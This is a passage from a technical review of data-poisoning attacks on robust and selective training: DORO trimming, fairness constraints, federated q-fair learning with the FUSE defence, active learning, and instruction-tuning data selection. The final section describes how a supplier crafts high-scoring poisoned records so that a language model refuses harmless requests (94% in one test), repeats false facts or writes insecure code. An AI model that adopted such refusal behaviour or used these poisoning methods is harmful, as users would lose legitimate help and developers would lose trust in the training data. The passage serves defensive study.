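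DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 points to 4.0 for CVaR, and from 8.9 to 1.6 for χ²-DRO. Worst-group accuracy still varied by 13 to 17 points under DORO, compared with 8.6 under ordinary training.

Kumar and colleagues criticise DORO for wasting data, while Zhai and colleagues say that it throws nothing away. Both are partly right, because DORO ignores part of every batch, but an example dropped in one epoch can count in the next. Kumar and colleagues instead limit the weight that a high-loss example can receive. If that limit were five times the lowest weight, poison that made up 1% of the data could never receive more than about 4.8% of the total weight. This keeps rare examples in training, but also keeps the poison. Kumar and colleagues say that they are mainly concerned with accidental outliers,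 not malicious ones.

### What the theory guarantees

Zhai and colleagues prove that DORO limits the damage from any kind of outlier, as long as ε is at least the true share of outliers. Suppose that σ² limits the average squared loss on clean data for every model under consideration. Then the worst group's loss is at most the larger of

3 × DORO loss, and (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

This limit is loose. With ε at 1%, the second term is about 3σ when α is 10% and about 30σ when α is 1%.

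They also prove that no method can do much better in general. Suppose a developer must choose between model A, which has a loss of 0 on 99% of the training data and 10 on the other 1%, and model B, which has a loss of 0.5 on everything. If the 1% are genuine, model A has a CVaR of 1.0 at an α of 10%, so model B is better with a CVaR of 0.5. If they are outliers, model A is better because its CVaR on the clean data is 0. The training data are the same in both cases, so either choice could result in a CVaR that is 0.5 higher than necessary.

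Newer work tries to do better by measuring distances between examples as well as their losses. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the examples in one dataset must move to turn it into another. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) allows for both an average shift of up to ρ in the examples and arbitrary replacement of a fraction ε of them. Its method ignores the fraction ε that would have to move farthest, then minimizes the expected loss under the worst clean distribution that could have produced the rest.

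If the spread of the clean data is limited in every direction, and the loss of the best model changes by at most L per unit of distance, the extra loss on clean data is at most a constant times

L × (ρ + √(dε))

where d is the number of dimensions in the data. With 1% contamination, √(dε) is about 0.3 for ten dimensions and about 39 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The guarantee therefore says little about raw images. The researchers also prove a version in which d counts only the features that affect the loss, if those are a small number of linear combinations of the inputs. They point out that DORO doesn't protect against small shifts in the examples, and that its guarantee needs a condition on every possible model, whereas theirs needs one only on the best model.

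Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, consider a stronger attacker, who sees the whole clean sample and can then replace a fraction ε of it with anything. They also separate contamination of the training data from a shift between the clean data and the data the model is later used on, two problems that earlier work often combined. Their algorithm turns Wasserstein DRO into ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters. It then estimates the averages it needs robustly, so that a few extreme examples can't change them much.

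The resulting error grows in proportion to √ε and doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, although the required sample size does. But this result requires a model that predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs, a convex loss that doesn't change too steeply, and clean data with limited spread. Deep networks don't meet these conditions. Among the methods in the poisoning experiments, AFR comes closest to meeting them because it retrains only a network's last layer, but the earlier layers may have learned from the same poisoned data.

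DORO's guarantee and that of Nietert and colleagues also don't rule out most backdoors, because they limit the loss on clean data, and a model with a backdoor can do well on clean data. The guarantee for training under adversarial contamination could in principle cover a trigger, such as a small white square added to a photograph, because adding it shifts the test data. The model would have to be linear, and the developer would have to allow for shifts at least that large.

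### Poison that stays below the cut

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO only on datasets with natural outliers, not on poison designed to avoid being discarded. An attacker could make poison with a loss high enough to get extra weight but low enough that DORO keeps it.

Suppose that DORO drops a fraction t of the data. If all the poison has a lower loss than the dropped examples but still falls in the tail, its share of the weight is

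ε / (α × (1 − t))

This share is slightly higher than it would be without DORO, because the developer has dropped only clean examples. The table gives the share for 1% poison and an α of 10%, if DORO could sort the whole dataset at once.

| Fraction dropped | Weight share, poison has the highest losses | Weight share, poison just below the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5% | 5.0% | 10.1% |
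| 1% | 0% | 10.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 0% | 10.5% |

Moderately hard pictures, such as blond women labelled "not blond", would probably be enough, as they would with a fixed upper threshold on the loss. The attacker doesn't need to keep the pictures' losses just below the cut, which would be difficult because the attacker doesn't control the training and the losses change at every step.

Even poisoned examples with the highest losses can remain in training, because DORO chooses which examples to discard within each batch. In a batch of 128, a setting of 1% drops one example. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random batch contains two or more poisoned examples about 37% of the time, and all but one stay. Overall, about 43% of the poison would remain. A setting of 2% would reduce this to about 15%, and a setting of 0.5% would drop nothing, since half a percent of 128 is less than one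 example. Larger batches would reduce the problem.

The developer may also have no reason to discard enough examples. Zhai and colleagues chose ε by worst-group accuracy, and with α fixed at 20% on CelebA, the best value was 0.5%, which they suggest is close to the true share of outliers in the dataset. A backdoor might not change that choice. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues attacked Just Train Twice on CelebA, worst-group accuracy barely changed. A developer who tunes DORO by that measure could therefore choose an ε that suits the natural outliers but leaves half of a 1% poison in the training data.

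### What trimming does to minority groups

Trimming can remove the examples that DRO is supposed to help, since they also have high losses. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. Trimming 1% of the set removes 47 images, so if the waterbirds on land had the highest losses, 84% of them would be lost. On CelebA, trimming 0.5% could remove 59% of the blond men, and trimming 1% could remove them all.

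Zhai and colleagues' results show that this worst case isn't inevitable. On CelebA, a small cut raised worst-group accuracy, so many of the images that DORO dropped were probably mislabelled or otherwise unhelpful. Worst-group accuracy began to fall when the cut rose above 0.5%. Larger cuts may have removed more useful minority examples, but the accuracy figures alone don't show which examples DORO dropped.

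DORO could also keep dropping examples that it drops early in training. A model usually does worst on minority examples at the start, so DORO may drop them before the model has learned anything from them. The model then improves on the remaining examples, while the minority examples still have the highest losses unless what it learns from similar examples also applies to them. The group with the highest loss could therefore get no weight, while a slightly easier group gets a great deal.

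Some methods go further and give less weight to all examples with high losses. Kumar and colleagues describe one, min-min DRO, which minimises the loss under the most favourable reweighting of the data instead of the worst. Researchers use it to train on data with outliers. It would give little weight to hard poison, but also to blond men for as long as the model got them wrong.

Finding a good cutoff for discarding the worst losses requires group labels. Zhai and colleagues tried to choose the final model without them, for example by lowest CVaR or lowest DORO loss on the validation data, but found none of these strategies satisfactory.

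## Does knowing the groups or the contributors remove the weakness?

Knowing the groups or the contributors doesn't remove the weakness. A developer with group labels doesn't have to guess which examples belong to a minority group, but any method that gives a small group extra weight also gives extra weight to poison inside that group. On Waterbirds, 48 landbirds on land falsely labeled "waterbird" would join 56 genuine waterbirds on land and make up 46% of the group. If group DRO gave the four groups equal weight, the poison would receive about 11.5% of the total weight, slightly more than its 10.8% under Just Train Twice.

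Knowing the contributors helps only if the developer can tell an honest contributor with unusual data from a malicious one, and some fairness methods make the two look alike.

### Why equal error rates magnify a small group

Developers who have group labels often train a model to satisfy a fairness rule. One widely used rule, equalised odds, requires a classifier to make mistakes at the same rate in every group, separately for each true label. If a bank's model satisfies the rule, it wrongly refuses the same share of creditworthy men and creditworthy women, and wrongly approves the same share of men and women who will default. For two groups, the distance from this ideal is

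fairness gap = largest value, over the true labels y, of |error rate in group 0 on label y − error rate in group 1 on label y|

The developer sets a limit δ and trains the model so that its gap on the training data is at most δ. A limit of 0 means exact fairness.

A group's error rate is the share of its members the model gets wrong, so each example affects the rate more in a small group. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 creditworthy men and 50 creditworthy women. One more wrongful refusal raises the group's error rate by 0.1 percentage points for men and 2 points for women, so each woman's record has 20 times the influence of a man's on the group's error rate.

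Now an attacker adds ten records of creditworthy women that the model gets wrong. The women's error rate rises to 15 out of 60, or 25%. Without a fairness rule, ignoring the ten records would add only ten mistakes. With the rule, the model must either learn them or refuse another 150 creditworthy men to bring the men's error rate up to 25% too. Adding ten such records to the men's group would have raised its error rate only to 10.9%.

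### Attacks on equalised odds

*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an attacker can exploit this. The attacker wants to lower the model's accuracy on all test data, which makes this an availability attack, not a backdoor. The attacker knows the clean training data, the type of model and the fairness rule, but can't invent records. In the weaker version, adversarial sampling, the attacker only chooses which real records to add, without changing their labels. Someone who decides which loan files enter a database would have this power. In the stronger version, adversarial labelling, the attacker can also flip the labels.

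The attack chooses records one at a time. At each step, it looks for the record that adds most to a weighted sum of the model's loss and its fairness gap, then updates a stand-in for the victim's model. When the fairness gap has zero weight, the attack is the same as an earlier one on models without a fairness rule.

The researchers trained logistic regression models, which predict from a weighted sum of a record's features, on COMPAS and Adult. Adult contains 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups were defendants of two races in COMPAS, and men and women in Adult. Two methods enforced equalised odds:

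- The reductions approach trains a sequence of models and raises the cost of mistakes wherever the current one breaks the rule. The researchers used it with δ at 0.1 and 0.01.
- Post-processing takes a finished model and randomly changes some of its predictions, with probabilities that depend on the group and the prediction. It achieves exact fairness on the training data.

The table gives test accuracy when the attacker adds poison equal to 10% of the clean data, a poison rate of about 9%. Each figure under attack is the lowest that any version of the attack produced, averaged over 100 runs on COMPAS and 50 on Adult.

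| Dataset and attack | No fairness rule | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | Exact fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no attack | 93.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| COMPAS, adversarial sampling | 87.6% | 80.6% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| COMPAS, adversarial labelling | 84.8% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| Adult, no attack | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| Adult, adversarial sampling | 94.0% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
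| Adult, adversarial labelling | 89.3% | 85.5% | 80.9% | 81.1% |

On COMPAS, adversarial sampling lowered the accuracy of the ordinary model by 6 points and that of the model with δ at 0.01 by about 20 points. The exactly fair model ended with the lowest accuracy, but it started lower and lost about 17 points. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary model, because the researchers tried three versions of the attack on the fair models and only one on the ordinary model. But that version, designed for models without a fairness rule, also did more damage to the fair models than to the ordinary model, lowering accuracy to 78.0% with δ at 0.01.

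The losses on Adult look smaller partly because accuracy has less room to fall. A model that always predicts the lower income is right 81% of the time, and adversarial labelling left the two strictest models about as accurate as that. The sampling attack was also limited by its pool, which had only enough high-earning women to make up 7.7% of the clean data. At 10%, the attacker had to fill the rest with less harmful records.

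### Fair on the training data, unfair on everyone else

A fairness rule that holds on poisoned training data can fail on clean test data. On COMPAS, adversarial sampling made the fair models less fair on test data than the ordinary model, which had no fairness rule. The test fairness gap rose from 0.07 to 0.53 for the exactly fair model, from 0.06 to 0.37 for the model with δ at 0.01, and from 0.21 to 0.26 for the ordinary model.

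The sizes of the groups explain most of this. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective version of the attack put most of its poisoned records in the smallest subgroup, which consists of people in the smaller racial group with the rarer label. That subgroup makes up 7.2% of the 2,111 clean training records, or about 152. The attacker adds 211 poisoned records, enough to outnumber the genuine ones if all of them go into that subgroup.

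If the model gets 5% of the genuine records and all of the poison wrong, the subgroup's error rate is about 60%. The larger racial group has about 671 records with the same label and an error rate of 5%, so the gap on the training data is about 0.55. The researchers measured 0.54 for an ordinary model trained on this poison.

To close the gap without learning the poison, a fair model has to get 60% of those 671 records wrong too. They make up 31.8% of the data, so overall accuracy would fall by about 17 points, close to what the two strictest models lost. The test data contains no poison, so the smaller group's error rate returns to 5% while the larger group's stays at 60%. This leaves a gap of 0.55 in the opposite direction, compared with the measured 0.53.

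The calculation is rough, but other measurements fit it. The attack lowered accuracy more for the majority group than for the minority group under a fairness rule, and more for the minority group without one. Ordinary models ignored the poison, getting almost none of it right. Models with δ at 0.01 got about 20% of it right, and almost 40% when the attacker added twice as much. A model that learns part of the poison has less of the gap left to close by mistreating the majority, which is probably why these models had a smaller test fairness gap than the exactly fair model.

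Attackers did not always need to choose records carefully. On the Adult dataset with δ at 0.01, flipping the labels of randomly chosen records raised the test fairness gap from 0.04 to 0.24, more than the most damaging version of adversarial labelling did.

### How far the COMPAS result carries

The researchers made COMPAS easier to attack by cleaning it. A logistic regression model classifies only 66.6% of the original records correctly, which makes the effect of poison hard to see, so they trained another model and removed the 40% of records with the highest loss. The test data came from the remaining 60%. The cleaning reduced the smallest subgroup from about 17% of the data, where it would have outnumbered the poison, to 7.2%.

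The removed records then went into the attacker's pool, where they made up 2,112 of the 2,639 records. They kept their recorded labels, but those labels contradict the pattern in the cleaned data almost as flipped labels would. Adversarial sampling on COMPAS is therefore closer to adversarial labelling than its name suggests. The attacker's choice of records still mattered, since hard records picked at random lowered accuracy only to 88.2% at δ = 0.01.

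The poison rate was also far above the 1% used in most of the backdoor experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA. In addition, logistic regression can't learn exceptions the way a deep network can. A deep network that memorised the poison could satisfy the rule on the training data without mistreating the majority, but it might then learn what the attacker intended.

### Contributors who send updates instead of data

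In federated learning, the data stay with the clients, such as phones or hospitals. In each round, every client sends a central server an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the shared model's parameters, and the server combines the updates. A malicious client can send any update, whatever its data contain. This gives it more power than an attacker who can only add training examples, because that attacker can influence the model only through the updates that honest training would produce from the poisoned data.

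Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, used this power to make a model less fair without making it less accurate. Their malicious clients train to minimise

ordinary loss − λ × unfairness

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about unfairness. One of their measures was demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive answer. On Adult, two malicious clients raised this difference from 0.37 to 0.50 when the server simply averaged the updates, while accuracy stayed at about 71%. FairFed, which gives more weight to clients that improve fairness, did no better and also ended at 0.50. FairTrade, in which each client applies a fairness constraint during its own training, started at 0.02 and ended at 0.08.

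The attackers targeted fairness instead of accuracy, so this doesn't settle whether fairness rules make models easier to poison. It does limit the general claim, since a model with a fairness constraint kept a small gap under attack. When the researchers divided the data among clients by the sensitive attribute, FairTrade's gap was still only 0.09 with two malicious clients, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 58%. Accuracy with plain averaging fell further, from 72% to 50%, so the fairness constraint doesn't explain the loss.

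Clients can also lie about group membership. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who swap the recorded gender or race in their own data, add noise to their updates, or do both. In its proposed defence, the server keeps a small set of clean data and extends it with synthetic examples. The server scores each update by its distance from a reference model and its fairness on this data, and uses only the updates whose combined score passes a threshold. Group labels therefore help against an attacker only if someone else supplies or checks them.

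### Why a high loss looks like an attack

Some federated methods try to be fair to clients instead of demographic groups. In q-fair federated learning, the server minimises

average over clients of (client's loss)^(q + 1) / (q + 1)

The slope of this formula gives each client a weight equal to its loss to the power q, so an honest client sends

(client's loss)^q × ordinary update

At q = 0, every client counts equally. A client with ten times the loss of another gets ten times its weight at q = 1 and a hundred times its weight at q = 2. The extra weight helps a hospital whose patients the shared model serves badly.

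Giving more weight to clients with high losses also increases the influence of a client whose data are poisoned. Suppose ten honest clients each have a loss of 0.2, and an eleventh has mislabelled data and a loss of 2. At q = 1, if all the clients' ordinary updates are equally large, the eleventh client gets half of the total weight without cheating during training, instead of the 9% it would get if all clients counted equally.

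A malicious client that does cheat can hide behind the same rule. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a preprint from October 2026, analyse a server that receives only the finished product of weight and update. Take two clients whose ordinary updates are identical, with q = 1. The first is honest and has a loss of 2, so it sends twice its ordinary update. The second has a loss of 0.2 and should send a fifth of its update, but it multiplies the result by ten. The server receives the same list of numbers from both. In general, for any positive factor k,

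(k × loss)^q × (update / k^q) = loss^q × update

so no calculation on the product alone can recover the loss. Clients could report their losses separately, but this would reveal more about their private data, and a malicious client could report a false one.

Discarding the largest updates is therefore a poor defence, because honest clients with a high loss are supposed to send large updates. (Standard federated defences can harm minority groups in a similar way even without this weighting.)

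### The shape of an honest update

The direction of an update contains information that its size doesn't. Suppose every client's photographs of cats come from the same distribution, and likewise for dogs, so that clients differ only in how many of each they have. A client with 70% cats and 30% dogs then sends, before weighting,

0.7 × cat direction + 0.3 × dog direction

where each direction is the update that a client with only that class would send. The coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. If the client's loss is 2 and q is 1, they become 1.4 and 0.6, which add up to 2. In theory, the sum of the coefficients equals the client's weight.

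The weighted updates of honest clients lie inside a cone whose edges are the class directions. Multiplying an update by a positive number keeps it inside the cone, but reversing it or adding random noise usually takes it outside. Earlier methods that required the coefficients on the class directions to add up to 1 fit weighted updates badly. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the share of an update's squared length that such a model left unexplained rose from 0.19 to 1.08 after weighting, which is worse than predicting zero. With the cone, this share was 0.18 both before and after weighting.

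FUSE, the defence that Sun and colleagues built on this structure, works as follows in each round:

1. The server calculates a direction for every class from a trusted set of 20 labelled examples per class.
2. For each update, it finds the non-negative coefficients that reproduce the update most closely.
3. The scale test rejects updates whose coefficients add up to more than 2.5 times the median.
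4. The cone test rejects the updates that the class directions explain worst, until the server has rejected as many as it expects to be malicious.
5. The server adds up the remaining updates and divides by a total based on their estimated losses, so that high losses don't make the step too large.

The researchers tested FUSE on three image datasets and AGNews, a set of news articles, with q at 1. In each attacked round, four malicious clients joined ten honest ones. For each dataset, the table compares FUSE's accuracy under the worst of seven attacks with that of the best alternative. It also shows the share of updates rejected in the first 300 rounds by FUSE and by H-nobs, an earlier method that discards the largest updates. High-loss clients are the 20% of honest clients with the highest loss.

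| Dataset | Worst-attack accuracy, FUSE | Worst-attack accuracy, best alternative | High-loss honest updates rejected, FUSE / H-nobs | Malicious updates rejected, FUSE / H-nobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.9% | 43.8% | 0.2% / 35.0% | 98.7% / 63.3% |
| MNIST | 92.4% | 88.5% | 1.7% / 35.7% | 96.1% / 61.1% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 78.3% | 61.2% | 0.0% / 24.0% | 99.8% / 66.1% |
| AGNews | 77.8% | 64.4% | 9.7% / 22.2% | 85.7% / 68.6% |

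The gains in worst-attack accuracy range from 3.9 to 30.1 points, and FUSE rejected between 0 and 9.7% of the high-loss honest updates. The two tests catch different attacks. In a single run on CIFAR-10, removing the scale test lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 52.4% against an attack that multiplies an honest update by five. Removing the cone test lowered it from 79.3% to 36.7% against an attack that sends an invalid mixture of classes.

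FUSE failed badly in one case that doesn't show in the averages. On AGNews, under the ALIE attack, which keeps malicious updates close to honest ones, FUSE rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates and none of the malicious ones. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, but the clients that the weighting should have helped lost most of their influence during those rounds.

The honest clients in these tests were also fairly similar. In a snapshot from each dataset, the loss at the 90th percentile was at most about 1.5 times the loss at the 10th. At q = 1, the scale test would flag an honest client whose loss was more than 2.5 times the median, and at q = 2 the limit would be about 1.6 times. A hospital with very unusual patients could exceed either limit. The formal guarantee for FUSE is even narrower. It ensures that the scale test flags no honest client only if their coefficient sums are within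 a factor of about 1.6 of the median.

### What the server still has to know

FUSE also depends on a good estimate of how many clients are malicious. When the server expected four and there were none, it rejected four of the ten honest clients in every round. Accuracy barely changed on MNIST, but the 20% of clients with the highest loss kept only 53% to 79% of their weight across the three image datasets. Underestimating the number hurt accuracy more. On MNIST, accuracy under the worst attack fell from 92.4% to 81.9% when the server expected two malicious clients and there were four. A threshold that adapts to the data spared more honest clients when there was no attack, but it caught only 71% to 79% of malicious updates, while rejecting a fixed number caught 88% to 97%.

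None of the seven attacks was a backdoor, and the researchers measured accuracy, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. A client that trained honestly on a few poisoned photographs might send an update well inside the cone, and it is unknown whether FUSE would catch it.

An attacker who knows about the cone can craft an update that lies inside it. Sun and colleagues built such an attack by combining the class directions with non-negative coefficients whose sum passes the scale test. The resulting update can fit the cone better than a typical honest one. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced final accuracy from 82.4% to 65.6%. The damage was greater earlier in training, when four versions of the attack held accuracy between 12.7% and 20.9%, compared with 54.1% without an attack. Only one version has a final result, so the stronger ones may do more lasting harm. Copying a high-loss honest client's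 update did much less damage, since that update still helps the model learn.

Another attack avoids the tests altogether. To save computation, FUSE examines only the final layer on the image datasets, which for CIFAR-10 means 5,130 of about 11.2 million parameters. An attacker can send a normal-looking final layer and reverse the changes in every other layer. This attack made training collapse on all three image datasets. The CIFAR-10 model still collapsed when FUSE examined every parameter.

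## Are systems that select hard examples instead of reweighting them also exposed?

Systems that select hard examples are also exposed to poisoning, and strict selection can concentrate poison more than reweighting does. Selection gives a weight of one to the examples that enter training and zero to the rest. Just Train Twice gets closer to selection as it adds more copies of the selected examples, because the unselected ones count for less. On CelebA, discarding the unselected images would have raised the poison's share of the training set from 7.5% to 8.7%.

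But these systems don't always select poisoned examples automatically. Just Train Twice selects mislabelled pictures because their labels contradict its predictions. Many selection systems instead score examples before anyone has labelled them, or score text that has no single right answer, so the attacker has to design the poison to get selected.

### How far selection can concentrate poison

Suppose a pool of N examples contains m poisoned ones, and the system selects k examples. The budget is the selected fraction, k/N. The survival rate is the share of the poison that the system selects. In these terms, the enrichment factor is:

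enrichment = (selected poison / k) / (m / N)

Swapping k and m gives

enrichment = (selected poison / m) / (k / N) = survival rate / budget

The survival rate can't exceed 100%, so the enrichment factor is at most 1 divided by the budget. The table lists this limit for several budgets.

| Budget | Largest enrichment factor | Largest share of selected data, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
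| 15% | 6.67 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 5% | 20 | 20% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% |

Stricter selection allows bad data to become more concentrated among the selected examples. The enrichment factor is the bad data's share of the selected examples divided by its share of the full dataset. If a system selects a fraction s of the data, this factor can be at most 1/s. CVaR has the same limit, with its tail fraction α in place of s. In the backdoor experiments, Just Train Twice selected 11.5% of the CelebA images, which limits the factor to 8.7, and the poison almost reached that limit, with a factor of about 8.7.

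### An early attack on active learning

Active learning reduces labelling costs by having people label only the examples that should improve the model most. The system trains on a few labelled examples, picks more from a large unlabelled pool, sends them to a human annotator and trains again. The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples for which the current model's predictions are least certain.

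An attacker who can add examples to the pool can exploit this rule. In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) tested such an attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 6s. The classifier started with five labelled images of each digit and chose one more at a time from a pool of 190. Before each choice, the attacker added an artificial image that lay exactly on the classifier's current decision boundary, where its uncertainty is greatest. From many such images, the attacker picked the one whose label was expected to help the classifier least. The attacker knew all the training data and the exact boundary, but could not influence the labels. A 2014 attack seems to have worked only because it allowed the annotator to make mistakes.

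Uncertainty sampling chose the attacker's image every time. Averaged over ten trials, the attack turned it from the best selection rule into the worst. The attack slowed learning in general and did not plant a backdoor. In a simpler test with two features, the attack did damage for about the first 15 labels. After that, the decision boundary was nearly right, and extra labels close to it may even have helped.

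As a remedy, Miller and colleagues had the system choose randomly between two selection rules. With probability p, it used maximum expected utility, which picks the example whose label should improve the classifier most. Otherwise, it used uncertainty sampling. Under attack, the classifier did better as p rose from 25% to 75%. Without an attack, all the mixes performed about equally well.

Neither alternative to uncertainty sampling worked as well alone. Maximum expected utility learned quickly at first but ended up with a worse boundary, and it tended to pick too many examples from one class. Purely random selection withstood the attack but did poorly when there was no attack. Uncertainty sampling is also good at finding classes that nobody has labelled yet, which is a reason to keep it as one of the selection methods.

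The test favoured the defence because the attacker deliberately added the images with the lowest expected utility, which a rule that selects the highest would avoid. An attacker who expected a mix of the two rules could choose images that satisfy both, although those would probably do less damage.

### Poison made to look uncertain

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, used active learning to plant a backdoor. In their scenario, a developer wants to adapt a working image classifier to a new kind of input, such as blurred or noisy photographs. The researchers built the pool of candidate images by distorting test images until the classifier got them wrong. The system then selected 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds, or 10% in total.

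The ALA attack alters 0.5% or 1% of the incoming images. The attacker starts with images from the target class that the model is already unsure about and adds a trigger, which in the main tests is a faint wave pattern. The attacker then searches for small changes, such as in noise or brightness, that make the model even less sure. Annotators give these images their correct labels, so this is clean-label poisoning.

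The researchers tested three rules for measuring uncertainty:

- Entropy is −Σ p × log p, summed over the probabilities p that the model gives to the classes. It is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly.
- Least confidence looks for the lowest probability on the model's favourite class.
- Margin looks for the smallest gap between the two most likely classes.

These rules can disagree about which image is harder. An image with class probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% has a smaller margin than one with 40%, 30% and 30%, but the second has higher entropy and a lower top probability.

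The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poison. The enrichment factor is the survival rate after the search divided by the 10% budget. The success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. It appears to include images that already belong to that class, so with ten classes a rate of about 10% means the backdoor has no effect.

| Selection rule | Poison selected, before search | Poison selected, after search | Enrichment after search | Attack success rate after search |
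|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 0.9 | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 3.6 | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 8.9 | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 9.6 | 48.2% |

The search raised entropy, and its effect carried over better to least-confidence selection than to margin selection. Spreading probability over many classes lowers the top probability but doesn't necessarily bring the top two close together.

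Without the search, the trigger can make poisoned examples less likely to be selected for training. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the model classified images altered with a different trigger with such high confidence that the entropy rule selected only 2.0% of them, compared with 12.8% under random selection. With the search, the entropy rule selected 62.2%.

### How strong the active-learning attack is

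Zhi and colleagues report success rates of up to 94%, but this figure comes from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the attack depended little on the selection rule. The next table gives the results on all three datasets for the wave trigger at 1% poison. The last column shows the results when the researchers put all of the poison into training from the first round.

| Dataset | Random | Margin | Entropy | Least confidence | All poison selected at once |
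|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 52.2% | 60.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21.6% | 27.0% | 34.2% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| SVHN | 84.4% | 90.6% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% |

They also claim an improvement of 43% over random selection. The largest gap in their results is 41.5 points, on SVHN with 0.5% poison, where the success rate was 92.6% under least confidence and 51.1% under random selection. But 51.1% was the lowest random-selection result across four versions of that test, and the highest was 74.0%. Against the average of the four, about 64%, the gap would be 29 points. The gain of about 32 points on CIFAR-10 is better evidence, because the random-selection results varied less there.

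Getting the poison selected does not guarantee that the backdoor works. On SVHN, the other trigger stayed at 10% even when all of its poison entered training. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, it reached 66.6% when the researchers selected everything, but only 34.9% when the least-confidence rule selected 77.5% of the poison. The changes that make the model uncertain about an image may have weakened the trigger.

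A more important limit is that the attacker must be able to read the model's parameters. When the researchers prepared the poison on a model with a different architecture or different random starting values, the system selected the poison no more often than random selection would, and the attack's success rate fell to the level seen with random selection. Standard techniques for making attacks transfer between models did not help. Models that perform equally well are apparently unsure about different images.

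A developer might also notice the attack during labelling. The CIFAR-10 pool holds about 10,000 images, and each round selects about 100. At 1% poison, the least-confidence rule selected 81.9% of the poison in the first round, so about 82 of the first 100 images were poisoned, all from one class. The trigger may be hard to see, but an annotator who receives 82 pictures of ships in one batch has reason to be suspicious. An attacker could avoid this by poisoning fewer images or making the model less uncertain about some of them, but the attack would probably have a lower success rate.

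Like Miller and colleagues, Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing between selection rules at random or combining several. They did not test this, but their attack did poorly against the margin rule when the attacker had prepared for a different one, which supports the idea. Mixing in random choices would also have lowered accuracy only slightly in their experiment. With the wave trigger at 1% poison, after the full search, accuracy on clean images from the pool was 2.8 points lower with random selection than with the best uncertainty rule on Fashion-MNIST, 2.0 points lower on SVHN, and no different on CIFAR-10. But the pool contained only images that the model had got wrong. In a pool with many easy images, random selection would waste more of the labelling budget.

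### Language models trained on a selected subset

Developers teach language models to follow instructions by training them on records that pair a request with a good response. They often collect these records from public datasets and outside suppliers, score them automatically, and train only on the highest-scoring ones. A malicious supplier can get harmful records into the training data by writing them to score well.

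Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, call this attack utility-hijacking. The supplier in their attack can't change the selector, the training, the evaluation or anyone else's records, and can't see which records the developer finally selects, but does have a copy of the selector or something close to one. For each request, the supplier writes several responses that all carry the intended harm and submits the one with the highest score.

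The researchers tried to make models refuse harmless requests, repeat false facts or write insecure code. In the main tests, poison made up 9% to 10% of the pool and the budget was 15%, so the enrichment factor could not exceed 6.67. They tested six selectors:

- IFD, which scores records by difficulty.
- DEITA and AlpaGasus, which score quality.
- LESS and BIDS, which score influence, meaning how much a record should help the model on a chosen task.
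- InsTag, which favours a varied set of topics and tasks.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares how hard a response is for a model to predict with and without the instruction. A record is difficult by this measure if the instruction does little to help the model predict the response.

With IFD as the selector, ordinary refusal records had an enrichment factor of 1.21, and choosing the highest-scoring versions raised it to 6.07. The trained model then refused 94% of harmless requests, compared with 0% for a model trained on clean data. Its score on a general capability test barely changed, from 73.2 to 73.0, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed the attack.

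An enrichment factor of 6.07 means about 91% of the poison survived, compared with 18% before the supplier adapted it. At a poison rate of 9% to 10%, the adapted poison made up 55% to 61% of the training data, and a model trained mostly on refusals will refuse a lot. The 0% baseline comes from clean data, not from unadapted poison, so comparing the two refusal rates doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptation.

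A separate test with the influence-based selector LESS comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. The adapted refusal records had an enrichment factor of 5.18, and the trained model refused 19% of harmless requests. When the researchers drew the same number of records at random from the same pool, the factor fell to 1.11 and the refusal rate to 1%. Enrichment doesn't predict harm very well, though, since IFD had a factor of 6.07, only slightly higher than LESS, but a refusal rate of 94%.

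### The same selector can block one kind of poison and favour another

The table gives the enrichment factors for adapted poison at a 15% budget, with survival rates in brackets. A factor below 1 means the selector dilutes the poison.

| Selector | Type of score | Refusals | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | Difficulty | 6.07 (91%) | 3.63 (54%) | 0 (0%) |
| DEITA | Quality | 0.93 (14%) | 3.59 (54%) | 6.67 (100%) |
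| LESS | Influence | 5.18 (78%) | 0.09 (1%) | – |
| AlpaGasus | Quality | – | 0.17 (3%) | – |

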